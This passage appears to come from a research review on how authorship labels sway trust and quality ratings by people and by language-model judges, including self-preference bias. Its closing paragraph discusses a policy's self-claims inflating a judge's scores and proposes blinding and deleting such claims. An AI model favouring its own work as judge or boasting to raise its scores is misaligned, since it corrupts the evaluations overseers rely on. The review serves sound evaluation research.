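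*Label Effects* tested whether people's trust in answers to health questions depends on who they are told wrote them. Professionals wrote some of the answers and GPT-4o wrote the others, and each answer was labelled as human-written for some readers and AI-generated for others. Forty people rated their trust in the answers at 3.80 out of 5 with the human label and 3.67 with the AI label, a small difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. All eight language models in the study also gave higher ratings with the human label. The AI label lowered people's trust even though they trusted GPT-4o's answers more than the professionals' (3.85 against 3.62).

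The study also found that the models' attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to the computation, were denser on the label than on the answer. This is weaker evidence than the ratings, because a meaningless tag in the same place drew even more attention. Attention to a label therefore doesn't show that the label changed the verdict.

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate how logical some online comments were. Comments with faulty reasoning averaged 3.35 out of 5 when the label named a human author and 2.40 when there was no label. Three language models gave much the same scores whatever the label. Two of them, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were also tested in the health study, so the disagreement between the studies probably has more to do with the task than with the choice of models. A model can find a fallacy in the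 text alone, but trust in medical advice reasonably depends on who wrote it, and satisfaction with a chatbot seems closer to trust.

Labels can also affect how models judge quality. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose story ingredients from a fixed list and then score one another's choices out of 7. Scores averaged about 4.9 when the prompt described the choices as the judge's own and 4.5 when it attributed them to another model, regardless of which model had made them. Without labels, the judges still appeared to favour their own work, but this effect disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave more than four fifths of their scores at two neighbouring points on the scale. Well-known model names can have larger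 effects. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Claude's score fell from 60% when its work was labelled as its own to about 18% when it was labelled as Gemini's.

Model judges need blinding as much as people do, and *Label Effects* recommends it. Blinding may be harder in long conversations. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested got better at identifying their partner's model family as the conversation went on.

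Removing the label also leaves the policy's claims about itself in the transcript. In *From Expectation to Evaluation*, Sun and colleagues found that statements which raised expectations raised models' scores as well as people's. They describe the models' adjustments as consistent and traceable, which might make them easier to correct than people's. A developer could also delete these claims before the judge reads the conversation. The policy would then gain nothing directly from boasting, false modesty or honest warnings, so the developer would have to reward accurate warnings separately.
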